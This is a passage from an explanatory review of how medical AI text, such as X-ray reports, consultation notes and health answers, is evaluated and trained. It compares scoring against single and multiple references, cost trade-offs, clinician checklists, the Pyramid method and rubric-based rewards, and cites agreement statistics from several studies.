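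With a single reference from a strong model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU agreed with people over 72% of the time. With a single reference from the weakest model, agreement was 60.9%, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer (65.1%). Five references raised agreement to 74.2%. Using a good reference instead of a bad one therefore raised agreement by at least 11 percentage points, while adding four more references raised it by about two. With 889 questions, two points is not much more than the standard error. Reference length also mattered. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, and agreement with them was only 69.5%.

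The researchers then trained models by reinforcement learning on the 5,000 instructions where the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Most of their experiments used one reference per instruction. Training with BLEU as the reward raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 34.3 to 44.6 on four tests graded by an LLM judge. Training with a reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences, raised it to 45.9.

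A model trained with five LLM-written references beat most versions of the same model trained with a single reference from that set. This suggests that using several references can help, but a single well-chosen reference may do as well. The single-reference versions trained on answers from Claude or from OpenAI's o4-mini matched the reward model.

Chang and colleagues also tested creative tasks, where training on a single reference might do harm because many different answers are good. The model trained on BLEU scored 66.7 and the one trained with the reward model scored 67.2, so single-reference training evidently didn't make individual answers worse. But the judge graded each answer separately, so the test couldn't show whether the model had started to write the same kind of story every time.

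These results are encouraging for the method in general, but they provide little evidence about expert disagreement. Language models wrote all five references, and models trained on similar data may write more alike than five doctors do. BLEU also combines references by pooling their word sequences, so the experiment tested neither mean nor max scoring. A medical version would train the same starting model twice, once against one clinician's text and once against several clinicians' texts on the same cases, then have other clinicians compare the results without knowing which was which.

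### What extra references cost

If a radiologist needs three minutes per report, writing a second reference for each of the 2,882 MIMIC-CXR studies that Jeong and colleagues used would take 144 hours. Doing the same for the 80,000 cases on which Hein and colleagues tuned CheXagent would take 4,000 hours, and adding four references to each case, to make five, would take 16,000. The five GPs in the consultation-note study spent about 150 hours on only 57 consultations, though most of the texts they worked on were notes they had to correct.

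There is also the question of whether the money would be better spent on more cases. Suppose the gap between two models' scores varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.1, and varies with the choice of reference with a standard deviation of 0.2. Under mean scoring, the standard error of the average gap is

√((0.1² + 0.2² ÷ references per case) ÷ number of cases)

With 3,000 reports in total, one reference for each of 3,000 cases gives a standard error of 0.0041, while five references for each of 600 cases give 0.0055. Using more cases always gives the smaller error, because a new case averages out variation both between cases and between references, while another reference for the same case averages out only the second. The advantage is even larger for chest X-rays, since the hospital has already paid for the first report on every case. Neither choice removes the effect of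 a habit that all the writers share.

Extra references are easier to justify when the score on each case matters, when cases are scarce, as with rare diseases, or when researchers want to use max scoring. They are also the only way to get an expert-against-expert score. A few hundred cases would be enough for that. At three minutes per report, writing two more references for each of 300 X-rays would take 30 hours.

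Cahoon and colleagues had a model write the alternatives and experts check them, which should be cheaper than having experts write them from scratch. The checkers can reject a false or irrelevant answer, but they see only the alternatives the model produced. A clinician who started from the patient's record might have chosen different facts.

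## Scoring against an agreed checklist instead of a report

A metric that uses several references still compares one text with others. The alternative is to replace the references with a checklist of what a good text must contain, and score an output by which items it covers. The output's wording then matters much less, but someone still has to decide what goes on the checklist.

### Listing everything in the consultation

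Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022), in *Consultation Checklists*, developed such a method after the earlier study in which five GPs agreed poorly on what was missing from consultation notes. First, one expert clinician listens to the recording and lists every fact discussed, relevant or not, so there is no need to choose what belongs in a note. Details become sub-items, such as "1 day" under "headache". The clinician then marks each item as one of the following:

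- critical, if a missing or incorrect entry could lead to the wrong diagnosis or treatment, such as a cough in a suspected chest infection
- non-critical, if a complete note should include it but its absence wouldn't affect care, such as who the patient lives with
- irrelevant, such as the recent death of the patient's pet

Other clinicians then use the list to grade notes. A program splits each note into short statements, and the clinicians mark each statement as correct or incorrect and rate its importance. They also mark each item on the list as present in the note or absent from it. This gives two scores:

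precision = correct statements ÷ all statements in the note

recall = items present in the note ÷ all items on the list

A good note leaves out the dead pet, so it shouldn't reach a recall of 1. Recall calculated for critical items alone is a better test of whether the note is safe to use.

### How far two clinicians' lists agree

In a pilot, two clinicians separately wrote lists for the same ten mock consultations. On average, 93.7% of clinician A's items also appeared in B's lists, but only 78.3% of B's appeared in A's. B seems to have recorded more detail. Not all of it was trivial, since A's lists included only 78.6% of the items B considered critical.

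In one consultation, about a patient's left elbow, both doctors listed that the patient had first noticed the problem in the shower, but one marked this as critical and the other as irrelevant. Only one doctor listed pain around the swelling during the examination, and marked it as critical. Asking doctors for every fact therefore reduces differences in which facts they list but doesn't remove them, and the doctors can still disagree about importance.

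In the main study, one clinician wrote checklists for 20 real consultations, and three others used them to grade a model's notes. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.739 for whether an item was present and 0.672 for whether a statement was correct, both above the usual minimum of 0.667, but only 0.522 for importance.

Savkov and colleagues also calculated agreement on the number of errors, as the earlier study had done. Alpha was 0.969 for omissions, compared with 0.374 for the GPs who had no list, and 0.726 for incorrect statements, compared with 0.541. The researchers warn that the figures aren't directly comparable, because the consultations and number of graders differed. The three clinicians had also discussed their disagreements on two practice tasks. And a shared list makes high agreement on omissions likely, since all the graders will count more absent items when the list is longer.

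When graders use the same list, a fact missing from it can mislead all of them. In the paper's example, a list records that the patient felt cold but not that they wore more clothes than usual, so a note that mentions the clothes looks wrong. To check for this problem, the clinicians listened to the recordings afterwards and could revise their verdicts on the statements. They changed only 3.9% of the verdicts, mostly from incorrect to correct. The check didn't cover facts missing from both the list and the note.

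Checklists don't save clinicians time at first. Writing one for a ten-minute consultation took about an hour and produced an average of 56 items. Each grading task then took 45 minutes: 5 to read the list, 15 for each of two notes, and 10 to listen to the recording and revise the answers. At that rate, grading five notes would take 80 minutes without the recording, while the earlier GPs needed at most an hour with it. But later studies can reuse a list for any number of new models.

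### Using the checklist as a reference text

The researchers also joined each list's items into one text and used it instead of the clinician's note as the reference for automatic metrics. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each metric's resulting scores and the human grades. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-3 count shared single words, word pairs and word triples.

| Metric | Clinician's note as reference | Checklist as reference | Increase |
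|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.493 | 0.553 | 0.060 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.376 | 0.570 | 0.194 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.348 | 0.424 | 0.076 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.431 | 0.636 | 0.205 |
| BERTScore | 0.375 | 0.580 | 0.205 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.003 | 0.284 | 0.281 |

Every correlation rose. The paper describes BERTScore's gain as the highest, at 20.5%, but its correlation rose by 0.205, a relative increase of 55%. ROUGE-L gained just as much, and Levenshtein distance gained more, though its correlations weren't statistically significant.

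These gains probably overstate the benefit. The human grades were the average of precision and recall, which the clinicians had calculated from the same checklists. A metric that compares a note with the checklist therefore has an advantage in predicting those grades, much as metrics did in the earlier study when the reference was a corrected copy of the output. A fairer test would use grades from clinicians who had not seen the checklists.

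### Weighting facts by how many experts mention them

The importance marks depend on one clinician's judgement. An older method for news summaries instead bases its weights on summaries written by several people. Nenkova and Passonneau proposed it in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004) because comparing summaries with a single human one gave erratic results. Human summaries could score as low as 0.1 and machine summaries as high as 0.5.

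In their Pyramid method, annotators split several people's summaries into facts and match the facts that mean the same thing. A fact's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. The few facts that everyone mentions form the top of the pyramid, and the many that only one person mentions form the base. The score is

pyramid score = total weight of the summary's facts ÷ highest total possible with the same number of facts

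Suppose four radiologists report on the same X-ray. All four mention an effusion, three mention an enlarged heart and one mentions a small nodule, so the weights are 4, 3 and 1. A report that mentions only the effusion and the nodule has a total of 4 + 1 = 5. The best possible total for two findings is 4 + 3 = 7, so the report scores 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71.

A report that mentions only the effusion scores 4 ÷ 4 = 1, because the formula measures how well the report chose its findings, not whether it included enough. In *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) therefore describe a modified score, which divides by the highest total possible for a summary of average human length. The four radiologists mention two findings on average (8 ÷ 4), so the divisor is always 7.

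| Findings in the report | Total weight | Original score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 4 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Effusion and nodule | 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Effusion and enlarged heart | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 8 | 1 | 1.14 |
| Effusion, enlarged heart and a finding nobody mentioned | 7 | 0.88 | 1 |

Unlike single-reference scoring, the Pyramid method doesn't penalise an otherwise complete report for adding the nodule, because one of the four radiologists mentioned it. But the modified score doesn't penalise the extra finding in the last row either, and that finding could be false.

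The nodule has the lowest weight in the example, although it may matter most to the patient. Nenkova and colleagues state that the weighting assumes equally capable writers. If three radiologists overlooked the nodule and one saw it, the method counts their oversight as evidence that the nodule is unimportant. Weighting by clinical consequences avoids this problem but depends on judgements of importance, and the three clinicians grading consultation notes agreed least on those.

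The method also needs several writers. Nenkova and Passonneau tested it on three sets of news articles with ten human summaries each. With a pyramid built from one person's summary, a score could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on whose summary they used. When a pyramid from nine writers showed a clear difference between two summaries, a pyramid from one writer reversed their order in 8% of comparisons. This no longer happened with four writers, and Nenkova and Passonneau recommend using four or five. For X-rays, that would mean paying for at least three more reports per case.

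A checklist loses most of its benefit when the data set has only one reference per case. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) adapted a version of the method to such a data set by extracting up to 16 facts from each reference. Graders can credit a fact however it is worded, but the list contains only what one writer chose to include.

### Checklists as training rewards

A checklist can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where researchers usually call it a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical question, with a reference answer in view. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid. In one version of the method, an LLM judge checks each criterion separately:

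reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

An essential criterion has a weight of 1, a pitfall 0.9, an important criterion 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. In the other version, which did better overall, the judge reads all the criteria and gives the answer a single grade from 1 to 10.

The researchers compared rubric scoring with a judge that graded each answer from 1 to 10 directly against the reference answer. They report "small but consistent gains" for rubrics. The paper's headline improvement of up to 31% is relative to a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference.

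In one experiment, they trained the same starting model on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with physician-written criteria, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a reference answer nor a rubric | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
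| Rubric physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues write that even the weakest rubric version significantly surpassed direct scoring against a reference, but the difference is negligible (32.0% against 31.7%). Rubrics written by another model, also without references, led to a score of only 31.1%. The clear gains came from rubrics based on an expert's knowledge, either directly or through a reference answer. The test may also favour rubrics, because HealthBench itself grades answers by checking criteria.

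A rubric written from one reference can carry the reference author's choices into the reward. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose) but recommends starting with about 150. The rubric makes "about 150 mEq" essential, although the model was instructed to use the reference only as guidance. An answer that met every other criterion but recommended a different cautious dose would score 4.3 ÷ 5.3 = 0.81. If another doctor would defend that dose, the answer loses marks for disagreeing with one author, as it would with single-reference scoring.

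Other comparisons don't settle how large the advantage of rubrics is. In *AMARIS* (2026), a model trained with a judge that had the reference answer scored 2.0 points lower on HealthBench than one trained with the paper's own rubric method. In *ARES* (2026), a reward based on comparison with a reference answer gave the highest HealthBench score of the rewards tested (50.13), but the lowest average across all benchmarks.

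*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reduced the dependence on one author by having three language models propose criteria and keeping only those that all three proposed. A model trained on these rubrics scored 32.7 on a harder part of HealthBench, compared with 23.6 to 26.0 when the rubrics came from only one of the three models. Each result comes from a single training run. The researchers acknowledge that the models may share an error and that requiring unanimity can remove useful criteria. If clinicians wrote the lists, the same rule would exclude most findings that few of them mention. For example, if 30% of clinicians would include a nodule, three chosen at random would all list it in only 2.7% of cases.

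They also found that yes-or-no criteria may encourage long answers, since every extra statement might satisfy another criterion and a wrong statement gets the same score as a missing one. When they gave 1 for a correct statement, 0 for a missing one and −1 for a wrong one, the score rose from 32.7 to 36.4.

### What a checklist can and cannot remove

Scoring against a checklist removes most of the effect of wording and order, because a grader can tick an item however it is worded and wherever it appears. Some of that effect returns if a word-overlap metric compares the output with the checklist's text. Ignoring order also has a drawback, because a report that leaves an urgent finding until the last line gets the same marks as one that opens with it.

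Experts who would select different facts for a report would also select different facts for a checklist. The score also depends on how the checklist's author divides those facts. If a checklist has one item for an effusion and one for a nodule, a report that omits only the nodule has a recall of 0.5. If the author splits the effusion into its presence, side and size, the same report has a recall of 0.75. *QAPyramid* (2024) describes the Pyramid method as more reproducible than direct rating, but identifies three problems with how it splits references into facts.

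One way to keep a single doctor's view of a case from determining the checklist is to use the same list for every case. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, derived 25 yes-or-no questions from clinicians' feedback on about 22,000 consultations, collected by Abridge, a company that sells note-writing software. The questions cover one section of the note, the assessment and plan, and are general, such as whether the note specifies follow-up for each problem. But a general list can't include the one symptom that a particular note must mention. A model that Gunjal and colleagues trained with the same four general criteria for every question did worse than one trained with criteria written for each question.

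A checklist can't establish what is true. The recording usually can for a consultation note, which is one reason the method suits general practice, but there is no equivalent record for checking an X-ray report. A pyramid built from the ten centres' reports on the same woman's spine would have an empty top tier, because no finding appeared in all ten. If a checklist's author reads a shadow as pneumonia, a report that calls it partly collapsed lung fails the item.

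Doctors can also disagree about whether an answer meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians judged criteria to be met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. Differences in how strict physicians generally were explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, so replacing the strictest graders would hardly help.

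Disagreement was more common when the question lacked information or was ambiguous (28.0%) than when there was no such uncertainty (13.2%). Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference (13.4%). More complete questions might therefore prevent some disagreement, although these categories explained only about 3% of its variation.

Experts' answers can also score poorly on experts' checklists. *Rubricon* (2026) stopped treating HealthBench's human-written answers as ideal references after finding that they didn't score highly on the benchmark's criteria. Some of the answers may be weak, or the checklists may require more than a doctor would normally write. In either case, a model's checklist score needs an expert's score for comparison, just as a ROUGE-L score does.

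Clinicians can use a checklist to record a disagreement in advance. An item could accept either "pneumonia" or "partly collapsed lung", or it could require the report to mention both. But several clinicians would have to discuss the case before anyone wrote the list. In the main consultation study, one clinician wrote each list alone, and most of the rubrics used for training came from language models.
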